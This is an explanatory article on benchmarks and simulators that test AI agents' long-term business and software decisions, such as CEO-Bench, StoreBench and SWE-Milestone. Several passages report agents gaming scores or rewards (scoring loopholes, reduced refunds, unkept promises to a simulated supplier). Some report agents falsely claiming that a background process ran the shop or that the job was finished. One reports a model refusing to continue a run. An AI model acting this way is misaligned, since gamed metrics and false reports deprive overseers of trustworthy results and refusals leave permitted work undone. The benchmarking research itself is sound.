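The forecast was that the shared database would take 10 fewer hours per change, but separate services turn out to take 10 fewer. Faster delivery did predict fewer hours in the older projects. But changes to shared tables also become harder as more code depends on them, and delivery speed doesn't capture this, so the surrogacy condition fails. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same reversal, known as the surrogate paradox, in a case where customers' short-term engagement rises but fewer stay in the long run.

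Surrogacy can also fail, according to that paper, because something unrecorded may influence both the early measurement and the late outcome. For instance, skilled teams may deliver quickly and also write code that is easy to change. A design that speeds up delivery by skipping work wouldn't make a team more skilled, so the faster delivery wouldn't be a sign that the code will be easy to change.

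More early measurements can help. Suppose the older records also include T, the number of tables in each program that several parts wrote to, and the best forecast is 45 − 5F + 2T. This gives 45 − 30 + 20 = 35 hours for the shared database and 45 − 20 + 0 = 25 for separate services, which matches what happened. But the start-up had to know that shared tables mattered, and the older projects had to vary enough in T to show its effect.

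An architecture decision also stays in effect long after it is made. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods estimated the long-term effects of short treatments, such as a training course. A shared database affects every change for as long as the company uses it, so three months of measurements may miss effects that begin in the second year.

Companies that run online experiments already use indexes of this kind. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of their practice, describes short-run effects measured after seven days or over the length of a typical experiment. These companies can run many experiments on large numbers of users, whereas the start-up chooses its database once. Checking the index also takes a long time, because its forecasts have to be compared with what actually happened. *Estimating long-term treatment effects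 without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine long-running randomised trials in development economics to do this.

The third condition is a particular problem for AI agents. Records from human teams may be of little use for judging code that agents write and maintain, because agents may deliver quickly whether or not the design is sound. Even MIRAI, which was trained on millions of papers, became less accurate for papers from 2020 onwards. Li and Jacobson attribute this to a change in the mix of fields.

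Using the forecast as a reward would make it even less reliable. An agent could lower T by giving every service its own tables while the services still depended on one another through constant network calls. The forecast would become more favorable, but the code would be just as hard to change. The developer would then need to wait three years for results from projects that agents had designed, and refit the index to them.

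## Simulated companies and projects that compress time

A developer with no archive of old decisions can generate outcomes by simulating a market and letting an agent run a company in it. Several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly to test agents and occasionally to train them. Their results are good evidence of where agents lose track of delayed consequences, but much weaker evidence that an agent that succeeds in a simulation would decide well for a real company.

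### What a simulator makes possible

The program can simulate three years in the time the agent takes to make its decisions, which removes most of the wait. It can also go back to the day the clinic-software start-up chose a shared database and let the agent choose separate services instead, which gives a comparison that a real company's history lacks.

A simulator can also expose both options to the same random events. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses separate random number generators for different parts of a simulated market, so an agent that pays for market research discovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever it has done elsewhere. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates a clothing shop in which the same sequence of actions always produces the same accounts. If the results of two options have a correlation of ρ when they share random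 events, a comparison needs only 1 − ρ times as many runs as with independent random events. With ρ = 0.8, the 1,570 projects per architecture in the earlier example would fall to about 310.

The designer also supplies a score, such as cash on the last day, though people may still dispute whether it measures success.

### Running a software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. In each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions, using 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research, adding server capacity and negotiating with large customers. It can also query a database of 19 tables. The simulation ends after 500 days, or earlier if cash falls below zero, and the score is the cash that remains.

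The customers belong to 26 groups with hidden preferences. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality that rises with the price, and will accept a plan within budget only if

perceived quality ≥ quality required at that price

Suppose a customer perceives a quality of 60 and requires 50 at $20 a month but 65 at $40. This customer will subscribe at $20 and refuse at $40. If several plans are acceptable, the customer picks the one that exceeds the requirement by the most. If none is acceptable on a billing day, the customer cancels. The agent sees only the effects of this process, such as cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

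The agent often spends money immediately and sees the benefits later. Research projects take days or weeks, and their gains are uncertain. Customer satisfaction affects reputation, and the simulator multiplies the expected number of new prospects by a reputation factor. If poor support halves that factor, the same advertising brings in half as many prospects on average, some time after the company saved money on support. A competitor also responds to the agent's improvements by raising customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the total gain, so after a 10-point improvement in quality, customers expect another 2 to 5 points.

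Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Only three finished above the starting balance, and all three finished below a simple program that doesn't use a language model. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes an earlier version of the benchmark that gave a different result.

| Agent | Best run, earlier version | Best run, later version | Bankruptcies in three runs, later version |
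|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | Not reported |

Three models beat the rule-based program in the earlier version, so whether AI agents can beat a simple rule in this simulation depends on the version. The Decoder reports that one of the three Fable 5 runs ended because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two. The later table also omits GPT-6 Astra, so it may understate what the newest agents can do.

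Ranking by the best run also favours risky strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models, but its other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. If those count as zero, its average was about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than $365,346. An investor might still prefer GPT-5.6 Sol for its higher average, but the founders of a real company get only one run. All the runs used the same random seed, so they are evidence about only one version of this market.

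### How the strongest runs differed

Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base until the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 attracted more customers early and built up cash, but then became passive and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest but wound its customer base down to zero by day 420.

Two of the three best runs ended with the company having money but no customers. This can be sensible when the score is only the cash held on day 500. For the clinic-software start-up, it would mean abandoning forty clinics to improve the bank balance. An agent trained on this score could learn to plan 500 days ahead but also wrongly learn that a company should give up its customers for cash.

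The stronger models did show some skills that matter outside the simulation. Chen and colleagues asked agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. They also spent more of their advertising money on the best channel for each customer group, which they had to work out from past sales. Both wrote programs to estimate how many customers would renew and how much cash would remain under different assumptions. The study also counted how often agents wrote "if" in their notes, but that is a much less convincing sign of planning.

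Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't help, as no model that Chen and colleagues tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that the agents also struggle to coordinate decisions towards a short-term goal. But 50 days gives a company that starts with no customers little time to earn back its spending, so this test can't show whether poor planning or a shortage of time caused the result.

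### Vending machines and online shops

An earlier simulator, *Vending-Bench* (2025), gave agents a vending machine to stock and run. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered products sensibly and noticed that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent emails to protest. The run shows how one misunderstanding can ruin the rest of a simulation, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

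According to *AutoVend* (2026), a successor called Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one vending machine. Other simulators cover a supermarket, a cross-border shop and groups of online stores that share a warehouse.

Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because the supplier is played by a language model, which may reward unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might get a discount by promising a huge order next month that it will never place. If the simulation has no penalty for breaking the promise, training would make such promises more common. CEO-Bench avoids this by calculating almost all outcomes with fixed rules. Chen and colleagues also argue that success in Vending-Bench accumulates fairly steadily, whereas the simulated company in CEO-Bench has to make large investments that pay back much later.

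Prioritisation is easier to see in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), where an agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, managing employees and choosing which contracts to accept. Some clients are adversarial, and the payroll grows. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the initial $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost an eleventh as much to run. Some agents failed because they took on too much work at once.

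StoreBench limits how much its agent can do in a day. In the shorter tasks, the agent can perform only 11 to 20 operations each half-day, so reading a sales report may mean shipping one order fewer. Growth in the shop's assets counts for 70% of the score, reliable shipping and refunds for 20%, and attendance for 10%. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested seven models on 11 tasks of 30 to 45 days, some with sudden changes such as a supplier failure or an unannounced fall in demand.

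The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700, while a scripted program called smart-triage averaged 0.764. The program also passed 97% of the tests, compared with the model's 49%. This second comparison is less informative because the researchers set each pass mark between the scores of the two best honest scripted programs, so smart-triage was almost certain to pass.

The agents often failed to prepare for future demand. In 178 of 693 attempts, they bought too little stock or bought it too late. Some also gave customers partial refunds to save money, and the shop later paid fines that cost more than full refunds would have.

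Over a full year, the ranking was very different. Four models scored between 0.966 and 0.976, far above smart-triage at about 0.76. This task had no sudden shocks, and the agents used different software that gave them more room for reasoning and a way to condense their history. Raghuvanshi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from that software, but the results show that current agents can manage a year of simulated time.

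The longer task also produced new kinds of failure. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited for it. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the job finished on day 185.

### Everyday projects that nobody finishes

A company simulator gives some credit for partial success, because a badly run shop still sells something. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests whether agents can finish whole projects. Its 32 everyday projects were collected from people with varied backgrounds and take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a project can take thousands of steps. Automatic checks and rubrics score each project on an average of 195 criteria.

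The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal software around it and 38.5% with a more capable agent system. No agent completed a whole project. That is unsurprising, because an agent that had a 38.5% chance of completing each of ten independent subtasks would finish about one project in 14,000.

Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria, and the agents did substantially better than when those subtasks came up inside a project. Testing an agent on separate subtasks therefore overstates how well it would handle the whole project. Part of the difficulty must come from what the project adds, such as earlier mistakes, a longer history to keep track of or choices that constrain later work. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong format for a guest list might discover the problem only when it has to print the invitations.

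The feedback in such a project still arrives within one episode, and a program can check whether the work is complete. HandsOffBench therefore measures an ability that long-term decisions require, but it doesn't show which of two workable plans would have been better.

### What losing to a simple rule shows

The rule-based program in CEO-Bench keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed. It concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The agents could have written a program like this, because they controlled the company through Python code. They did worse, which is some evidence that they don't reliably find a good plan and keep to it.

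But Chen and colleagues chose the rule's settings with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. The rule therefore benefited from many runs of the company, while each agent had to learn how the market worked during a single run. The results show that an agent running its first simulated company does worse than a rule already tuned to the simulator. A fairer comparison would tune the rule and let the agents practise on the same markets, then test both on different ones.

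The rule's success also raises doubts about what the simulation tests. Chen and colleagues designed a changing market so that agents would have to adapt, but a program with fixed prices outperformed all of them. Adapting may still be worth a lot, since the researchers roughly estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. But nobody has shown that any strategy can come close to that figure, and reaching $15 million doesn't require much adaptation.

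People also lost to a rule in StoreBench. Eleven contractors with e-commerce experience ran the shop through an interface with the same limits on operations, after reading advice similar to smart-triage's rules. They averaged 0.708, above every model on the short tasks but below smart-triage. Raghuvanshi and colleagues calculated that average after replacing three early attempts with later ones, two of them by people who had received coaching. The average for first completed attempts was lower, at 0.656. Mechanical rules also beat human judgement in many of the comparisons that Kahneman and Klein reviewed, so losing to a rule doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks the judgement of an experienced person.

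The software that connects a model to its tools also affects performance. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, two popular coding systems, the agents took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this. The high scores over a full year in StoreBench also came from agents using Claude Code, so a system that lowers earnings in one simulator may be harmless or helpful in another.

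### Training agents in simulated businesses

Raghuvanshi and colleagues also used their shop to train Qwen3.5-27B with group-relative policy optimisation. The model made 1,080 attempts across five tasks of 7 to 15 days. At first it learned nothing, because it almost never made a profit and every loss has an official score of zero, so the attempts in each group scored alike. The researchers then let the training reward go below zero, which distinguished small losses from large ones.

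On the 11 longer tasks, which were not used in training, the average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373 and the share of profitable attempts rose from 3% to 72%. The model shipped more orders on time and handled more returns, but it rarely changed prices and ordered new stock less often than before. It passed only 3 of 99 attempts and scored below a simple checklist program on every task.

The gains therefore came mostly in routine work, where mistakes are penalized quickly, rather than in buying stock, where the money comes back later. The training tasks may have been too short to teach such investments, and the researchers expect that learning to price and buy well would take longer training. Some of the improvement was just efficiency, since the original model used up its 150-turn limit in 97 of 99 attempts, usually with much of the task left.

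A poorly designed reward would have made this problem worse. If an agent earns a reward for cash at every step and the training discounts later rewards, buying stock looks like a loss, so the agent learns to sell what it has and stop reordering. StoreBench offers a reward at each step that counts unsold stock at its liquidation value. These rewards add up to the shop's final growth in assets, so they can give earlier feedback without changing the final goal.

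The test tasks had different events from the training tasks, but the same shop, products and hidden rules of demand. The experiment therefore shows that skills carried over to new situations in one business, but not that they would carry over to a different business, let alone a real one.

*AgentMercury* (2026) tested transfer more widely. It trained models on tasks from automatically generated business scenarios, then tested them on existing benchmarks that had no part in the design. The trained models improved in seven of eight business domains. This is encouraging for general skill with tools, but such tests don't follow a decision for years to see whether it was sound. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning methods for agents have been tested mainly on tasks similar to the training tasks. How well the resulting skills transfer to new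 environments remains an open question.

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to train language models in simulated economies with both short-term and long-term rewards, where they would learn pricing, stock control and lending. Such economies could provide more varied practice than a single shop, but their designers would have to specify many more causes and effects.

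### What the designer has already decided

CEO-Bench can represent some prioritisation decisions, such as whether to spend money on research or advertising, but not the start-up's choice of database. Chen and colleagues reduced the product to a measure of quality because they found no reliable way to evaluate proposals for qualitative changes. The simulator has no code for the agent to organise.

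A designer could add architecture to a simulation by writing a rule for its effects, such as that each shared table adds three hours to every later change. Over enough changes, agents would learn to choose separate services. If the figure were ten minutes, they might learn to choose the shared database. Either way, the agents would be learning the designer's estimate, and nobody could use the simulated results to check whether it was right.

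The same is true of business strategy. In CEO-Bench, competitors copy broad product improvements faster than improvements aimed at particular customers. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on targeted improvements, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Fable 5 may have worked out how this market behaves, which is a real skill. But an agent trained there long enough could just pick up a habit of specialising and carry it into industries where competitors behave differently. The competitor's strength also has a large effect. The task was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor.

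Designers also make mistakes that agents can exploit. After reviewing 756 early attempts and their own code, Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that an agent could quit after 5 of 60 periods and keep full marks for attendance. It could also refund 80 cents on the dollar and get full credit for handling a return. They fixed these faults and wrote a program that tries every known exploit, which now scores 0.039 on average. Such tests can detect loopholes in the scoring, but not mistaken assumptions about how real shoppers respond to a late delivery.

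Researchers could train agents in many simulated companies with different rules. Competitors might copy quickly in one and slowly in another, so no fixed strategy would work everywhere and agents would have to investigate each market before committing to one. Researchers could then test the agents in a simulator written by a different team, for example by training in StoreBench and testing in CEO-Bench. Success there would be better evidence of general judgement than success on new tasks in the training simulator, although both teams could have made the same wrong assumption.

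Benchmarks built from real code histories depend less on invented consequences, but a company simulator needs some other check against reality. A real shop can change its prices for some customers, measure the response within weeks and correct the simulator. But somebody would have to follow real projects for three years to check the assumed drawbacks of a shared database.

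## Benchmarks that make agents build on their own earlier code

Whoever builds a simulated company has to decide how much harm a bad software design does. Researchers can avoid making up that number by having an agent write real software, then giving it new requirements one at a time and making it extend its own earlier code. If the first design makes later requirements difficult, tests fail and costs rise within hours.

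Most coding benchmarks score an agent's bug fix before anyone changes the code again, so they don't test how well the agent builds on its own earlier code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) found that evaluation still centres largely on the outcomes of individual tasks.

### How an early choice becomes expensive

Suppose an agent builds the clinic start-up's booking software from four requirements, seeing each one only after finishing the previous one. To record who will treat a patient, it can put the practitioner's name in a field of the appointment record or keep a separate database table that links appointments to practitioners. The accompanying table gives invented figures for the lines of code the agent would have to write or change with each design.

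| Requirement | Name in one field | Separate table |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book an appointment with a practitioner | 40 | 70 |
| 2. Refuse double bookings | 20 | 30 |
| 3. Send reminders that name the practitioner | 20 | 25 |
| 4. Allow two practitioners at one appointment | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 230 | 140 |

A score taken after three requirements would favour the wrong design, the single field, because both versions pass every test and the single field has taken 80 lines while the separate table has taken 125. Then the clinics ask to book operations that need a surgeon and an anaesthetist. With the separate table, the agent adds a second row for the appointment. With the single field, it has to change how the program stores appointments, convert the old records, and rewrite the double-booking check and the reminders, and it may well break one of them.

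### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems that unfold in this way over three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth stages.

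The specifications describe only what a user could observe, such as commands and their output, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself. It never sees the tests. At each stage it starts a new session with its files from the previous stage but no memory of the conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code.

A stage counts as solved only if every test passes, including those from all earlier stages. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models from six providers. The results below cover seven of those models. They are from May 2026 and predate GPT-6 Astra.

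| Model | Stages solved | Stages where all new tests passed | Stages where the core tests passed | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
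| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 |

No model solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 stages but solved only 29 of them. At the other 26, it failed only tests of features from earlier stages. Across the models, the share of stages that passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification mentions explicitly, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold. The last features may also be the hardest, though, and no agent attempted them on a well-designed program for comparison.

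### Measuring how code decays

The erosion score in the table measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch and loop.

mass of a function = number of paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with 25 paths and 100 lines, and ten smaller functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 25 × 10 = 250 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 250/350, or about 0.71. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

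Erosion rose in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. On one eight-stage problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to its main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and from 13 paths to 92. The agent wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing a shared function.

Human code was less eroded and less verbose than the agents' code. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects, and the agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step. The per-step comparison is loose because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a step in a human project is the gap between two randomly chosen commits (saved changes), often in a large, mature code base.

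Eroded code may not be harder for an agent to extend. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018) and a weak one with that stage's cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). The harm may take more than one stage to appear, or agents may cope with tangled code better than people do. Either way, erosion would be as easy to game as low coupling, since an agent could reduce it to zero by splitting its largest function into pieces with ten paths or fewer.

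Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts that asked for better code. One told agents to avoid giant functions, deep nesting and needless checks, and the other told them to plan first and tidy up at the end. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the planning prompt, it solved 8.2%. GPT-5.4 solved one or two percentage points fewer with either prompt, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved as many as before with the first and three points fewer with the second. The two prompts raised the cost of a stage by 12.1% on average.

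The code started out cleaner and then mostly decayed at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt improved its code between the first stage and the last. The agents did not solve more of the later stages, which suggests that cleaner code did not make those stages much easier. But the extra instructions may have distracted the agents from correctness, which could hide a benefit from the cleaner code.

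### A project's history as a graph of tasks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; previously called *EvoClaw*) took the later requirements from real projects. The researchers started with the commits between two releases of each of seven open-source projects, which covered five programming languages. A language model grouped the commits into milestones, each with one purpose, and inferred the dependencies between them, mainly from the lines that later commits changed. The researchers then rebuilt the code at each milestone and ran its tests, which exposed dependencies that the model had missed. This produced 98 milestones with 109 dependencies between them.

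The agent starts with the human-written code from the earlier release. It receives the written specification for a milestone after submitting the milestones that it depends on. The specifications average about 1,350 words. All the agent's changes stay in place. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the human developers' code at that point.

The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of the required new tests that pass, with precision:

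precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Frontier models scored over 80% on separate milestones. But when they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score in the July 2026 version was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones, and the completed ones were mostly early. Scores fell most on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

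These scores make the agents' code look more broken than it is. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 but breaks 62 (1%) of the others, its precision is 18/80 and its score is about 37%. A single bug in a central function could break that many tests.

The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate throughout a project but broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's failures and attributed about 57% of the failure events to logic errors, where the agent had changed the right part of the program but written faulty code. The other two categories were missing components and unnecessary changes. None of the three covers a design that worked at first but later proved unsuitable, so the analysis can't show how much of the decline came from architecture and how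 much from ordinary unfixed bugs.

Within a model family, agents that read and searched more of the code tended to score higher, and the lowest scores came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) covers longer sequences, in which agents upgrade Python packages through 10 to 17 consecutive releases, building on their own earlier code. In runs from April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, with a precision of 80.6%.

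### Harder tasks or worse foundations

An agent could score low on a long project simply because the tasks are large. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 48 large tasks that all start from human code, so an agent's decisions in one task can't affect another. Each task is to turn one release of a Python project into the next, using the release notes and any linked discussions. The human developers changed an average of 610 lines in 21 files per task.

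GPT-5.2 solved 22.92% of these tasks, compared with 72.80% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark where each task is a single issue from a real project. The two figures come from different agent software, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Larger tasks were clearly harder. The tasks that no agent solved combined an average of 14.84 pull requests (proposed changes), compared with 1.67 for the easiest group.

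In their 2026 results, Le and colleagues report a best score of 25%, achieved by GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14.9% to 38.8%, because there are so few tasks. Their results table also lists GLM-4.7 at 39.58% and GLM-5 at 37.50% with one agent system, but at 4.17% and 8.33% with the other. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that about 64% of the tasks went unsolved by every combination of model and software, because then no model could have solved more than about 36%.

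SWE-EVO shows that agents can do badly on release-sized work even when they inherit good code. The comparison in SWE-Milestone is better evidence that inherited code matters, because the specifications and tests are the same in both conditions. But agents in the continuous condition inherit several problems at once, including bugs, missing features, awkward designs and a long working history. Giving agents the same next task on two versions of a program can separate these causes better.

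### Giving later results more weight

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 tasks from periods of real project history that average 233 days. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes requirements, and another changes the code. The score is a weighted average of progress over the rounds:

score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the progress after round i. It equals 1 when the code passes as many tests as the human version, and falls below 0 if the code passes fewer than it did at the start. With γ above 1, later rounds count more, the reverse of the usual discounting in reinforcement learning. Suppose one agent's progress is 0.6 after each of three rounds, and another's is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The first agent scores higher when γ = 1 (0.60 to 0.57), but the second scores higher when γ = 2 (about 0.67 to 0.60).

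Changing γ also changed the ranking of real models. Models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose when later rounds counted more, and those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek fell. In the March 2026 results, most of the 20 models avoided breaking any previously passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, so the March scores probably understate what agents can do now. By October 2026 the published benchmark had grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

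*SWE-Marathon* (2026) instead uses 20 very long single tasks, such as reproducing a whole software library, which take a median of 2,347 steps. It uses several kinds of check, including a judge agent, to make cheating harder. *Marathoner* (September 2026) reports that a specially trained model with 9 billion parameters beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on this benchmark. The result is encouraging for training on long tasks, but the requirements don't change during a task, so the benchmark tests endurance more than foresight.

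### What agents could learn from such sequences

Like simulated companies, these benchmarks could let agents try different designs from the same starting point and see the results within hours. But training on them would be expensive. One pass through a project in SWE-Milestone cost about $88 and took 2.7 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so a group of eight passes would cost roughly $700 at those prices.

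The larger problem is that the benchmark's designers chose the later requirements in advance. If the fourth requirement in the booking example had been a printable list of the day's appointments, the single field would still have been the design that took less work. Orlanski and colleagues removed problems that didn't meaningfully test design decisions, so agents in SlopCodeBench probably meet features that are hard to add to a rigid design more often than engineers do at work. An agent trained there might learn to prepare for every possible extension, which at a start-up with ten engineers could waste weeks on flexibility that nobody uses. As with simulated companies, researchers could reduce this bias by varying the later requirements so that the simplest design is sometimes the best.

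Benchmarks that replay the histories of real projects don't have to invent what happens later. Orlanski and colleagues object to them because people made the most important early decisions before the agent started work. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that models may have memorized later versions of these projects during pretraining.

These benchmarks barely test prioritisation. Deng and colleagues deliberately separated planning the work from doing it, so an agent can choose among the milestones currently available but can't decide that one isn't worth building. SWE-CI comes closer, because the agent that writes the requirements selects at most five urgent ones per round. But that agent works from failing tests that already define everything the finished program must do. The start-up's engineers have no such specification when they choose between adding features and rebuilding the scheduling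 code, and they could lose customers while they work on the wrong one.

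## Paired experiments on whether agents' code makes later work harder

Researchers can separate the effect of earlier code from the difficulty of a task by giving an agent the same later task twice, once on code that contains the developers' earlier change and once on code that contains an agent's version of it. The agent, the task and the tests stay the same, so the average difference in success estimates how much harder the task is when it builds on the agent's version instead of the developers'.

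Suppose an agent attempts 100 such tasks. It solves 40 from both versions, 12 only from the developers' code, 6 only from the agent's code and 42 from neither. The success rates are 52% from the developers' code and 46% from the agent's. The difference of −6 points comes entirely from the 18 tasks with different results. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 7 if each version had been tested on a different 100 tasks.

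A single pair is weak evidence, because agents' results vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, includes only sequences in which the developers' own changes pass the tests for all earlier changes, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete, so if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file.

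The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every task started in a new session, so only the code carried over, and the agents never saw the tests that scored them. The experiments produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks.

Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. Chance differences between runs don't explain this, because on the first task, where both versions start from identical code, the gap was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the loss rose to 14.0 points, with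 346 tasks solved only from the developers' code and 66 only from the agent's.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's code passed the earlier tests before the next task began.

| Agent's code before the later task | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
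| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passed, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The disadvantage disappears in the last row. When every test has to pass, the confidence interval is −0.5 to +6.1, which rules out all but a very small loss. But for the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a moderate loss is still possible.

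One sequence shows how an inherited failure can spread. An agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make a related part of the program accept text. The agent solved this when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

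The way the comparison is set up explains part of the large effect of inherited failures. For the second task in a sequence, code that fails earlier tests comes from an agent that failed the first task, while the developers' version contains a correct solution to that task. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change. A software firm would normally run its tests and reject such work, so the 14-point loss is probably larger than a well-run team would see. But the agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone, so the loss doesn't come only from counting the earlier failure again.

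### Code that passes its tests but still causes trouble

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did find that inheriting an agent's code made later work harder when that code passed its tests. In their method, CodeThread, they take an ordinary benchmark task, delete the bodies of the functions involved, keep the names and inputs, and have an agent rewrite the functions from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the existing tests and still fails the tests for the original task. An agent then attempts the original task on both the human and the agent version.

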